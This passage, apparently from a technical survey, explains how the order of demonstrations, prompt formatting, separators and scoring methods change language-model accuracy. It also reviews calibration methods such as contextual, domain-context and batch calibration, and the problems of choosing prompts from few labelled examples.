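Most of the bad orders failed by leading the model to give nearly every input the same label. *Calibrate Before Use* attributes this to a bias towards answers that are common in pretraining data or appear near the end of the prompt. Researchers can spot this failure without knowing the right answers. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues had each model invent new reviews and label them under different orders, then kept the four orders that gave the most evenly balanced labels. This raised the accuracy of the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%, which closed most of the gap to the best orders chosen in hindsight.

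### Do good orders carry over?

One order gave the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 an accuracy of 88.7% but gave the 0.8-billion-weight version only 51.6%. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues ranked the 24 orders by accuracy for each model and calculated the rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.05 between the 2.7- and 175-billion-weight versions of GPT-3. They also found no pattern in the labels, such as both positive reviews coming first, that worked consistently across models.

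The correlation of 0.05 is weaker evidence than it looks. The largest GPT-3 scored almost the same with every order of the film reviews, so its ranking of the orders may be mostly chance, and a chance ranking wouldn't correlate with any other. The fall from 88.7% to 51.6% is stronger evidence.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of reordering demonstrations with the effect of choosing different ones. For each task, they took ten sets of demonstrations and arranged each set in the same ten ways. Averaged over models and tasks, the standard deviation in accuracy was 2.0 percentage points across orderings of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets in the same arrangement, so order mattered almost as much as the choice of demonstrations.

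If the scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of about 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders. Some of that gap is due to chance. Each test had 500 questions, and if the model was equally likely to get a fifth of them right or wrong after any reordering, accuracy would vary with a standard deviation of 1 point even if no order was better than another. The variation is much smaller than in the GPT-2 results, but the prompts had 8 to 28 demonstrations and the models were newer and included at least one instruct model, GPT-5 nano.

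Li and colleagues also report that the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than a random order for another. This isn't surprising, because they defined an order by positions in an alphabetical list. Reusing an order might mean starting with whichever example comes fifth alphabetically, and there is no obvious reason why that should help with different examples.

### Writing the same prompt in hundreds of layouts

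Even a short prompt has far more possible layouts than four demonstrations have orders. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, wrote a small grammar that generates them, as part of a tool called FormatSpread. A prompt consists of fields, and each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a place for the text. The grammar can change:

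- the casing of the label ("Passage", "PASSAGE" or "passage")
- the separator after the label, which may be a colon, a dash, a space or a line break
- the spacing between fields, such as a comma, a line break or a pair of vertical bars
- the numbering of answer options (1, A, a, i or I) and the brackets around it

Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same words in their labels, so "Passage" may become "PASSAGE" but not "Text". Some further rules keep the reformatted prompts natural. If two fields had the same separator in the original prompt, their separators change together. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction must also refer to them as I and II.

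One of the tasks is to decide whether a passage involves a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Here is a prompt for it, with an invented instruction and passages, in one of the formats from the study:

```
Name the type of stereotype: gender, profession, race or religion.

passage:The schoolgirl got home at four. She played with her dolls.
 answer:gender

passage:Our plumber came on Monday. He was late again.
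 answer:
```

And here it is in another:

```
Name the type of stereotype: gender, profession, race or religion.

passage The schoolgirl got home at four. She played with her dolls.
 answer gender

passage Our plumber came on Monday. He was late again.
 answer 
```

The only difference is that spaces have replaced the colons. Sclar and colleagues report an accuracy of 4.3% with the colons and 82.6% without them. The score with colons is far below the roughly 25% that random guessing among four types would give. The model would score this low if, for example, it gave almost every passage the same label and that label was rarely right.

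### Finding the best and worst layouts cheaply

Format spread is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy over a set of equivalent formats. If *m*(*p*ᵢ, *D*) is the accuracy with format *p*ᵢ on dataset *D*,

$$\text{spread}=\max_i m(p_i,D)-\min_i m(p_i,D).$$

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 model runs per task. But the spread depends only on the two extremes, so it would be wasteful to measure the mediocre formats precisely. FormatSpread uses Thompson sampling, a method for deciding which of several uncertain options to try next:

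1. For each format, keep a probability distribution over its true accuracy. All formats start with the same one, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
2. Draw one random value from each distribution, and pick the format with the highest draw.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions, such as 20.
4. Update its distribution with the number of right and wrong answers, and go back to step 2.
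5. After half of the budget, search for the worst format in the same way, picking the lowest draw and keeping everything learned so far.

The distributions are beta distributions, which are convenient for counting successes and failures. If the original format has an accuracy of 0.6, every format starts at Beta(7.5, 5), which has a mean of 7.5/12.5 = 0.6. Suppose one format then gets 17 of 20 questions right and another gets 8. Their distributions become Beta(24.5, 8) and Beta(15.5, 17), with means of 0.75 and 0.48. A value drawn from the second distribution will be higher than one drawn from the first only about 1% of the time, so the search for the best format rarely tests the second format again. A format that has been tested only a few times still has a wide distribution, so the value drawn for it will sometimes be high enough for the search to test it again.

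With a budget of 51,200 runs, Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread. Dividing the runs equally among the formats came within 4 points, and another standard search method came within 11.

### How large the spread is

In their main experiment, Sclar and colleagues measured the spread over 10 random formats on each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the demonstrations and their order fixed. They tested LLaMA-2 base models and both the base and instruct versions of Falcon-7B, again taking the option with the highest probability as the model's answer. The median spread was 7.5 points. For a fifth of the tasks, it was at least 15 points in every test of LLaMA-2. The largest difference for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points.

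A spread can only grow as more formats are added. Going from 10 to 20 formats would raise it by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks, so a spread means little without the number of formats behind it. The larger runs covered 320 formats for each of the 53 tasks, with a budget of 40,000 model runs per task:

| Model | Median spread | Mean | A quarter of tasks at or above | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
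| LLaMA-2-70B, one demonstration | 0.171 | 0.221 | 0.292 | 0.876 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.148 | 0.562 |

These results are for models from 2022 and 2023. Giving LLaMA-2-70B five demonstrations instead of one did not reduce the spread much. A quarter of the tasks still had a spread of at least 0.310, and the largest spread was 0.841.

The two rows differ in more than the model. OpenAI didn't give users GPT-3.5's full probabilities, so Sclar and colleagues checked whether its written output began with the right answer. On the other models, that method gave larger spreads than using probabilities did, so it probably doesn't explain GPT-3.5's smaller spreads. GPT-3.5 is also an instruct model, and the researchers ran LLaMA-2-70B with its weights rounded to 4 bits to save memory.

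Format affected LLaMA-2-70B most on a task with a title, four sentences and two choices. The model's accuracy was 92% with the best format and 4% with the worst, where it picked the wrong choice almost every time.

No setting was reliably good or bad. The separator after the label had the clearest effect, but different separators gave clearly separate ranges of accuracy on only 22% of tasks. Casing alone never produced clearly separate ranges, though on one task changing the labels from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%.

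It isn't possible to improve a layout step by step, either. Sclar and colleagues changed one detail of a format, then another. Accuracy rose both times or fell both times in 32.4% of cases on multiple-choice tasks and 33.6% on the others. If small changes had steady effects, this would happen more often than chance, but three random numbers would also steadily rise or fall a third of the time, because two of their six possible orders do.

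### When two models change places

Which of two formats works better depends partly on the model, so comparing models on a single format can be unfair. Sclar and colleagues took pairs of formats and checked whether the better one for one model was also better for another. The better format was the same for LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B 57% of the time, for LLaMA-2-7B and Falcon-7B 56%, and for the base and instruct versions of Falcon-7B 61%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

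A fixed format can favour one model over another by accident. When one model beat another by at least 2 points with one format, a different format gave the other model a lead of at least 2 points about 14% of the time, both for LLaMA-2-13B against LLaMA-2-70B and for LLaMA-2-7B against Falcon-7B. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of the reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second, so researchers using different formats could publish opposite conclusions about the same two models, each supported by a significance test.

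A single character can have this effect on newer models too. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character between demonstrations, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols with instruct models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.0% with a line break and 33.7% with "&". By choosing the character, they could make any of three similarly sized models rank first. The differences were much smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranging from about 2 to 10 points. The 30 characters include some that few people would use between examples, such as a closing bracket.

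Some comparisons are more stable. *dQwen3.5* (2026) tested diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Its coding benchmark normally marks the program with the tags "[BEGIN]" and "[DONE]", and the researchers tried a Markdown code block instead. This changed scores by at most 6.2 points among models with up to 1.4 billion weights in their main network, and the paper calls the relative picture broadly unchanged. That is true of the large gaps, but some models with close scores swapped places. With the tags, CoDA scored 33.8% and one of its rivals 35.4%, while with the code block CoDA scored 37.0% and the same rival 36.6%.

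Sclar and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing models report a range of scores across plausible formats. They don't think this is always necessary, since someone building a product on one model only needs a format that works well enough with that model.

### Is the scoring to blame?

Models' answers may vary less across prompts than their scores do. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. If the answer key lists "car" and the model writes "automobile", a program that looks for "car" will mark it wrong. A new prompt can therefore change the score of a correct answer by changing its wording.

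Comparing probabilities can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a program checks only which of A, B, C and D is the most likely next token. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give all four letters tiny probabilities, and their ranking is a poor guide to the answer it would go on to give.

Hua and colleagues gave seven instruct models 12 versions of each prompt, which GPT-4o had written by rewording the original. They scored the answers by the usual methods and also had another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B ranged from 25% to 90% when they compared probabilities, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its standard deviation was about half a point. (They also give a range of 17 points for the judge's scores, which can't be right, because 12 scores with that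 range would have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points.)

Rankings also became more stable. On the same benchmark, the average rank correlation between prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the judge made almost no difference because the ordinary scoring program already recognised equivalent ways of writing a formula.

This is strong evidence that bad scoring can create most of the apparent sensitivity of instruct models to rewording. But a stable average can hide changes in individual answers. When people marked the answers to 50 questions from each of the six benchmarks, the answers from all 12 prompts got the same verdict on 73% of questions, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models used greedy decoding, so random sampling can't explain these changes. They mostly cancel out over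 a whole benchmark, but they can still affect a person who asks one question.

### How far the objection applies to base models

The objection is relevant to base models because researchers usually score them in these ways. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues compared the probabilities of the labels, and Sclar and colleagues either did the same or checked how the output began. Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 7.5 points when they compared probabilities, but between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model, when they checked the output.

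The scoring method can even change which format looks better. On the stereotype task above, the format with colons did far worse than the one with spaces when probabilities decided the answer, but better (61.2% to 33.2%) when the output had to begin with the right answer.

But a more lenient judge helps only when the model gives a correct answer in unexpected words, and base models often don't answer at all. Sclar and colleagues measured how often each format produced a valid option, right or wrong. The correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.64 to 0.76 for LLaMA-2 and above 0.9 for Falcon. The formats with low accuracy were largely the ones where the model didn't produce a valid option. Some of those outputs may have been correct answers in other words, which a lenient judge would accept, but others may have been a new passage or a repeated label, which no fair judge would credit.

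In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a maths prompt told models to put the result in a box and used the word "ANSWER" to show where. In 43.8% of its outputs, Qwen3-8B copied that placeholder instead of giving a result. A judge would mark these outputs wrong too, so solving the problem requires changing the prompt rather than the scoring. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) separately reports how much the format changes accuracy and how much it changes the share of outputs that a program can read.

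Comparing probabilities is a practical way to use a base model as a classifier, as well as a quick way to grade one. If a colon in the prompt makes the model favour the wrong label, the user gets the wrong label, whatever the model might have written in a free answer. The objection is stronger when researchers use the same probabilities to estimate what a model knows.

Sclar and colleagues also tested tasks where the model has to write its answer. On ten tasks with short answers, such as giving the second letter of a word or adding two numbers, the spread was still large. There is little room to reword a correct letter or sum, although a correct answer would still count as an error if the model wrote extra text before it. On 17 tasks with answers about a sentence long, they scored each answer by its similarity to a reference answer. With five demonstrations, a quarter of these tasks had a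 spread of at least 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure is noisy, and a lower score doesn't always mean a worse answer.

Hua and colleagues tested no base models, and they reworded instructions instead of reordering demonstrations or changing separators. Their result therefore doesn't show how much of the spread in LLaMA-2 would remain with a good judge. To find out, a study would have to let base models answer freely in many layouts and have people or a reliable judge separate unusually worded correct answers from outputs that never answer the question.

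## Why do small changes matter, and can the bias be corrected?

A model that gives nearly every input the same label when the demonstrations are in a bad order may still be able to tell the inputs apart. If the prompt is only making one answer more likely, it should be possible to measure that effect and cancel it. The 2021 study *Calibrate Before Use* tried this on GPT-3, after tracing the effect to three biases.

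### Three biases in GPT-3

Majority label bias is the model's tendency to predict whichever label is most common among the demonstrations. When a prompt contained more positive film reviews than negative ones, the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-3 mostly predicted "positive", although half of the test reviews were negative. The extreme case is a single demonstration. On a task with 14 topics, the model's average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because it often repeated that demonstration's topic. The bias also affects answers the model writes itself. With four demonstrations of a factual question, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four in the prompt, when only 24.7% should have.

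The recency bias favours labels near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh the bias towards the most common label. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. On the factual questions, it overused the answer from the last demonstration by 16.1 percentage points and the answer from the first by 8.5.

This bias helps explain why order matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. With a negative review followed by a positive one, the model's accuracy was 88.5%, and swapping them reduced it to 51.3%. If recency were the only bias, both orders should have about equally low accuracy, with the model favoring "positive" in the first and "negative" in the second. Perhaps another bias towards "negative" cancelled the recency bias in the first order and added to it in the second.

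One possible explanation is common token bias, the tendency to predict words that are frequent in pretraining text. On the task with 14 topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. How often GPT-3 predicted a topic correlated with how common the topic's name was in Google's Ngram data, with a coefficient of 0.67. This correlation is based on only 14 names and accounts for a little under half of the variation.

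These biases often just shift all of the model's probabilities in one direction. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "positive" such high probabilities that it mislabelled many negative reviews. Its probabilities still mostly separated positive reviews from negative ones, so raising the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 would have made it 94% accurate. But finding the right cut-off this way takes labelled reviews, and people often use few-shot prompts because they have hardly any.

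### A correction without labelled data

Contextual calibration, the method in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimates the shift by keeping the demonstrations in the prompt and replacing the new review with "N/A", an input with no content. An unbiased model would give both labels a probability of 0.5. After one negative and one positive demonstration, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 0.618.

To see how this leads to a correction, suppose that the prompt multiplies the score of each label *y* by an unwanted factor *b_y*. If *s_y* is the score that the input deserves, the model's probability *p_y* is proportional to *b_y s_y*. An input with no content should deserve the same score for every label, so its probability *c_y* is proportional to *b_y* alone. Dividing by *c_y* therefore removes the unwanted factor, and rescaling makes the results add up to one:

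$$q_y=\frac{p_y/c_y}{\sum_k p_k/c_k}.$$

Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "positive" and 0.3 to "negative" when the input is "N/A", and 0.6 and 0.4 when the input is a real review. Dividing the review's probabilities by those for "N/A" gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes from positive to negative because "positive" had a lower probability for the review than for "N/A". With two labels, the correction moves the cut-off for "positive" from 0.5 to its probability for "N/A", here 0.7.

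Brown and colleagues' correction for GPT-3 also divided an answer's probability by its probability after a neutral cue, but with no demonstrations before the cue. It could therefore correct for the bias toward common words, but not for the majority or recency bias.

In its main experiments, *Calibrate Before Use* averaged the model's output probabilities when given an empty input, "N/A" and a placeholder for a missing word. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 with four demonstrations, and its standard deviation over five random sets of demonstrations.

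| Task | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story (4 labels) | 61.0 ± 10.9 | 85.9 ± 1.3 |
| Type of question (6 labels) | 60.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 1.4 |
| Whether one statement follows from another (3 labels) | 45.2 ± 19.4 | 60.7 ± 6.7 |
| Film reviews (2 labels) | 93.6 ± 3.3 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |

The correction raised accuracy most where the bias was large, and it made the choice of demonstrations matter less. The paper reports gains of up to 30 points, but its results include a larger one. With no demonstrations, the largest GPT-3's accuracy on the 14 topics rose from 22.0% to 59.7%. The same model didn't improve at all on factual questions with four demonstrations.

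The method also introduces a new arbitrary choice, the neutral input. With one demonstration, accuracy on film reviews was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with "the" as the neutral input, 74.2% with "N/A" and 79.4% with "the man". All three inputs helped, but the 10-point difference between the best and worst is as hard to predict as the effect of a separator.

### When "N/A" isn't neutral

Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) found in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* that calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" tilted it towards "positive" on three sentiment datasets. This would happen if GPT-J treated "N/A" as slightly negative, because the method would then correct for a negative bias that real reviews don't cause. Using random English words as the neutral input avoided the problem.

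Bias can also come from the subject matter. On a task that asks whether tweets are hateful, GPT-J gave "neutral" and "hate" about equal probability when the input was a string of random English words. When the words were drawn at random from the dataset's tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, so the tweets' typical vocabulary was enough to produce the label. Contextual calibration can't detect this bias because the input it uses, "N/A", contains none of that vocabulary.

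Their alternative, domain-context calibration, replaces "N/A" with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. It averages the label probabilities over 20 such strings, each about as long as a typical input, and divides by that average as before. The table gives results for three tasks: detecting hate, irony and offensive language in tweets. The scores are macro-F1, which measures how well a model identifies each label and gives rare and common labels equal weight.

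| Model and number of demonstrations | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Domain-context calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, none | 56.0 | 30.9 | 65.9 |
| GPT-J, 16 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3, none | 51.5 | 36.2 | 61.4 |
| GPT-3, 16 | 48.0 | 49.8 | 63.1 |

Contextual calibration made both models much worse when there were no demonstrations. Adding demonstrations didn't remove the bias, since the uncorrected scores were slightly lower with 16 demonstrations than with none.

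Random words can fail too when a task compares two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, tested both methods on Google's PaLM 2 models. In one task, the correct label is "entailment" if a sentence contains the answer to a question. The smaller model scored 81.2% without correction, 56.9% with contextual calibration and 65.6% with domain-context calibration. Zhou and colleagues think that when "N/A" fills both slots, the model treats the second as following from the first because they are identical. "Entailment" then gets a high probability unrelated to the demonstrations, and the correction removes a bias that doesn't exist. Two strings of random words may also seem related by chance.

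Their own method does without a neutral input. It takes a batch of *M* real inputs, averages the log-probability of each label over the batch, and subtracts the average:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\Big[\log p(y\mid x)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log p(y\mid x_i)\Big].$$

Batch calibration needed only about ten unlabelled inputs to work well. Over 13 tasks, the smaller PaLM 2 model averaged 66.2% without correction, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration. The larger model averaged 75.2%, 77.8% and 81.1%, respectively.

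Batch calibration can't distinguish a biased prompt from a batch in which one label really is more common. Suppose 90% of a batch of emails are legitimate. A model gives the legitimate ones log-odds of 2 in favour of "legitimate" and the spam log-odds of −2, so it gets every email right. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. Subtracting this average leaves these emails correctly labelled, but a new legitimate email with log-odds of 1 would now count as spam. Contextual calibration makes a similar assumption, since it aims for equal label probabilities when the input has no content.

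This may be why batch calibration lowered the larger model's accuracy on three of the 13 tasks. On one of them, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.4%. When Zhou and colleagues used labelled examples to adjust the strength of the correction, the smaller model's accuracy on the same task rose from 68.6% to 74.3%, but batch calibration was meant to work without labels.

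### Why longer answers are harder to correct

These methods mainly address tasks with a short list of possible answers. *Calibrate Before Use* also covers some short written answers, such as copying the name of an airline from a sentence. For these, it corrects only the first token, because the rest of the answer was nearly certain after that. All three papers leave open-ended text to future work.

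Dividing by the probabilities after a neutral input such as "N/A" can favor irrelevant words when those probabilities are very small. Suppose the right first word has a probability of 0.1 after "N/A" and 0.5 after the real input, so its ratio is 5. An irrelevant word that goes from one in a hundred million to one in a million has a ratio of 100, so it would be chosen instead. This is very unlikely with only two labels, but a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Subtracting the neutral probabilities avoids this problem, and in *Calibrate Before Use* it worked better than dividing when the model wrote its answer rather than choosing between labels.

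It is also unclear what the corrected probabilities should be. Two sentiment labels can reasonably start out equally likely, but "the" should be more likely than "zebra" in almost any sentence. The right correction would change with each token, because each new token becomes part of the prompt. By the middle of a paragraph, there is no obvious neutral text to compare with.

Much of the bias in an assistant prompt is intentional. URIAL's three example answers work by making answers in the same style more likely. A correction that removed the demonstrations' entire effect would also remove that style, and you can't tell from the probabilities which part of the effect the prompt's writer wanted.

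### Layout as evidence about the document

The three biases describe how predictions go wrong, and the Bayesian account offers a reason why a language model would have them. The layout of a prompt is also evidence about which kind of document the model is continuing.

For example, a short prompt might come from a school worksheet, where the field after each passage holds a label, or from an exported database, where that field holds a person's name. If the two sources are equally likely before considering punctuation, and a colon after the field name is five times as common in worksheets, the colon raises the probability of a worksheet from 0.50 to 0.83. A human reader who knows what the writer wants ignores the colon. Demonstrations may not help much if they all use the same layout, because each one repeats the same misleading evidence. This could be why Sclar and colleagues found that using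 five demonstrations instead of one did little to reduce the format spread.

The majority label bias also makes sense on this account. If three of the first four reviews on a page are positive, the next one probably is too. If every proportion of positive reviews was equally likely beforehand, the probability is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 0.67. The bias is an error only because the researchers test the model on equal numbers of positive and negative reviews.

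A simple average over documents explains recency bias less well. It ignores order, so it can't account for GPT-3 going against the majority when the single negative review came last. One could add that pages often group similar items, so a list that has just turned negative will probably stay negative. But if the model had favoured "positive", one could just as easily have said that lists tend to alternate. Because this kind of explanation could fit either result, the observed result gives it little support.

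The account does predict that demonstrations that fit several tasks should help less than those that fit only one, and Tong and colleagues tested this. Their prompts paired countries with either a distinctive national sport, which makes the rule clear, or a sport less closely tied to the country. With two demonstrations, Qwen-235B-A22B, a model with 235 billion weights, scored 42.1% with the clear pairs and 26.5% with the ambiguous ones. With eight, it scored 60.2% and 20.2%, so more examples helped only when they were clear.

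A second task, which paired companies with people, only partly supports the account. Accuracy was again higher with clear pairs than with ambiguous ones, but going from two to eight demonstrations lowered the larger model's accuracy from 94.0% to 84.5% with clear pairs and from 71.3% to 64.8% with ambiguous ones. More evidence for the right task shouldn't lower accuracy.

Both tasks varied the content of the demonstrations. The claim about colons and capitals mostly fits results that were already known. To test it properly, researchers would count how often each layout appears in each kind of document in the pretraining data, then use the counts to predict, before running the model, which layout will work best.

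### How equivalent prompts drift apart

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for an explanation inside the network. Let **h**₀ and **h**₁ be the internal vectors that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let π be the probability of a particular next token. If the vectors are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates the difference in log-probability by the gradient times the difference between the vectors. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an upper limit:

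$$|\log\pi(\mathbf h_1)-\log\pi(\mathbf h_0)|\;\lesssim\;\lVert\nabla\log\pi(\mathbf h_0)\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf h_1-\mathbf h_0\rVert.$$

The prompts will give nearly the same probability if their vectors are close or if the output hardly depends on the vectors. Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the vectors grew from nearly 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient, which measures how much the output depends on the vectors, shrank, but not enough to keep the limit on the difference in probability from rising. By contrast, an image classifier moved pictures of the same kind of object closer together over most of its layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

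The comparison with the image classifier isn't quite fair, because its vectors were scaled to length 1 before distances were measured. Two such vectors are never more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 must come from unscaled vectors, and it may have grown partly because the vectors got longer. A high upper limit on the difference also doesn't mean the difference is large, since the vectors may differ in directions that don't affect the answer. And the Taylor expansion is accurate only for small distances.

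They also ran an experiment on the cause. While the model processed one prompt, they replaced its internal vector at a chosen layer with the vector from the equivalent prompt, then let the remaining layers run as usual. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of about 12 in probability. It fell to 1.66 when they replaced the vector a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. The difference fell in all 11 models.

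This confirms a prediction, but a fairly safe one, because a network that receives the second prompt's internal state should give an answer more like the second prompt's, especially with few layers left to run. The experiment shows where the difference passes through the network, but not why two equivalent prompts produce different vectors.

Several of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", but others stop after the last option, and after those a base model might continue the text by adding another option or starting a new question. The letters A to D would then all become less likely, even if their ranking stayed the same. Liu and Chu report that the template usually affected the score of the next token more than the question did, and that correct and incorrect options had similar differences in log-probability. One would expect both results if the template partly determines whether an answer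 comes next.

Their comparison of small edits may be more useful in practice. Typing errors usually moved the internal vectors further than stray spaces, capitals or punctuation did, and replacing words with synonyms usually moved them least. They attribute this to tokenization, because a misspelled word often breaks into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. This suggests why an edit that a reader barely notices can move the model's internal vectors a long way.

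### When more demonstrations help

The proof by Tong and colleagues that demonstrations come to outweigh the instruction concerns an ideal Bayesian predictor, and it assumes that the demonstrations can tell any two tasks apart. Once there are enough demonstrations, two prompts that differ only in their instructions, *i* and *i′*, satisfy

$$|P(y\mid \text{prompt with }i)-P(y\mid \text{prompt with }i')|\le 2\beta e^{-\alpha N}.$$

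Here *N* is the number of demonstrations, and α and β are positive constants. If α is 0.5, for example, the limit after ten demonstrations is less than 1% of 2β. For a real model, the limit includes another term for how far the model is from the ideal predictor. This term makes the theory harder to refute, because variation between prompts can always be attributed to imperfect pretraining. In *Calibrate Before Use*, for example, GPT-3's accuracy still varied widely between prompts with 16 demonstrations.

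The theory makes an exception only where the demonstrations come with different wrong instructions. To test this, they gave Qwen3-235B-A22B three-digit addition problems with between 1 and 50 demonstrations. The answers in the demonstrations were always sums, but the symbol between the numbers varied:

| Symbol in the demonstrations | Sensitivity to the symbol as demonstrations increase |
|---|---|
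| Always + | Stays near zero |
| Always × | High at first, then fades |
| A random mix of ×, / and − | Grows |

The model could apparently learn that "×" meant addition in this prompt, but not that it should ignore the symbols altogether.

Tong and colleagues say the last row confirms the exception. But their proof for this case only gives an upper limit on sensitivity that doesn't shrink, so sensitivity could still fade. An ideal predictor should cope with the mixed symbols. Suppose a wrong symbol makes addition ten times less likely, but an answer equal to the sum is a thousand times more likely under addition than under any other operation. Each demonstration then still multiplies the odds of addition by 100. If the model became more sensitive anyway, it probably wasn't reasoning like the ideal predictor in the theory.

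The experiment is still one of the better tests of these explanations, because the three prompts led to clearly different results and the theory had singled out the mixed one in advance. It is less direct evidence about base models, because the paper's appendix labels the model as the instruct version, whose training may make it more responsive to instructions. The appendix also describes the measurement differently, as changes in the log-probability of each correct digit. Arithmetic is also an unusually clear case, since a single worked sum almost rules out the other operations, while a film review with a label rules out much less.

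## Can a good prompt be chosen in advance?

Published results for few-shot prompting often come from a prompt that researchers chose by testing several on a large set of labelled examples. In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue that this hides how much labelled data the results required. If researchers use a thousand examples to choose the wording of a prompt that contains five demonstrations, the result took 1,005 examples, though the model seems to have learned the task from five. For instance, Brown and colleagues tried different phrasings and numbers of demonstrations to raise GPT-3's accuracy on held-out data. The developers of CLIP, an image classifier, reported a high "zero-shot" accuracy on a standard collection of photographs after tuning its prompts on the collection's 1.28 million labelled training images.

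Anyone with that many labelled examples could train a model on them instead, and if only a few are available, the prompt has to be chosen using those same few.

### Choosing with five examples

Perez and colleagues tested how well this works on nine GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, which had 82 million to 175 billion weights and no instruction tuning. The main task was to complete facts, such as where Dante was born. It covered 41 kinds of fact, with an average of about 12 candidate prompts for each. Some prompts were handwritten, and others were paraphrases or came from phrases in Wikipedia.

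They tried two ways of choosing a prompt with five labelled examples. Cross-validation puts four of them in the prompt, checks how much probability the model gives to the right answer for the fifth, and repeats this with each example left out in turn:

$$\text{CV}=-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log p(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{the other four examples}).$$

In the other method, minimum description length, the model predicts each example from only the ones before it, so it has no demonstrations for the first and four for the last. Both methods select the prompt with the lowest value. Because order matters, the researchers averaged over all 120 orders of the five examples.

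On average, the chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. They closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time and had roughly a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%.

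A single example can make cross-validation pick the worse prompt. Suppose prompt A gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 on all five examples, while prompt B gives it 0.9 on four and 0.01 on the fifth. The average log loss is 0.69 for A and 1.01 for B, so cross-validation picks A, even though B is the better choice if the fifth example is unusual.

### The best of twenty prompts

Testing on more examples helps, but the winner's score will still be too high. Suppose that twenty prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each one on its own 50 examples. The standard error of each score is

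$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times 0.3}{50}}\approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. The highest of twenty random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winning prompt will therefore look about 12 points better than it is, at around 82%, even though it is no better than the other nineteen.

Testing all twenty prompts on the same 50 examples reduces this exaggeration. Some examples are easy with any prompt and others are hard with any prompt. An easy set of examples raises all twenty scores together, so it doesn't help one prompt beat another. Only the luck that differs between prompts affects which one wins. If ρ is the correlation between two prompts' results on the same example, the exaggeration is about

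$$1.87\times 6.5\times\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

points, which is 8.6 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.4 for 0.8. To get an unbiased score, the researcher can test the winner once more on new examples.

Real prompts usually do differ in accuracy, so picking the winner helps, but by less than its measured lead. Suppose the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 points and each prompt is again tested on its own 50 examples. The winner will look about 15 points better than the average prompt. Only 5²/(5² + 6.5²), or 37%, of that lead is real, which is a little under 6 points.

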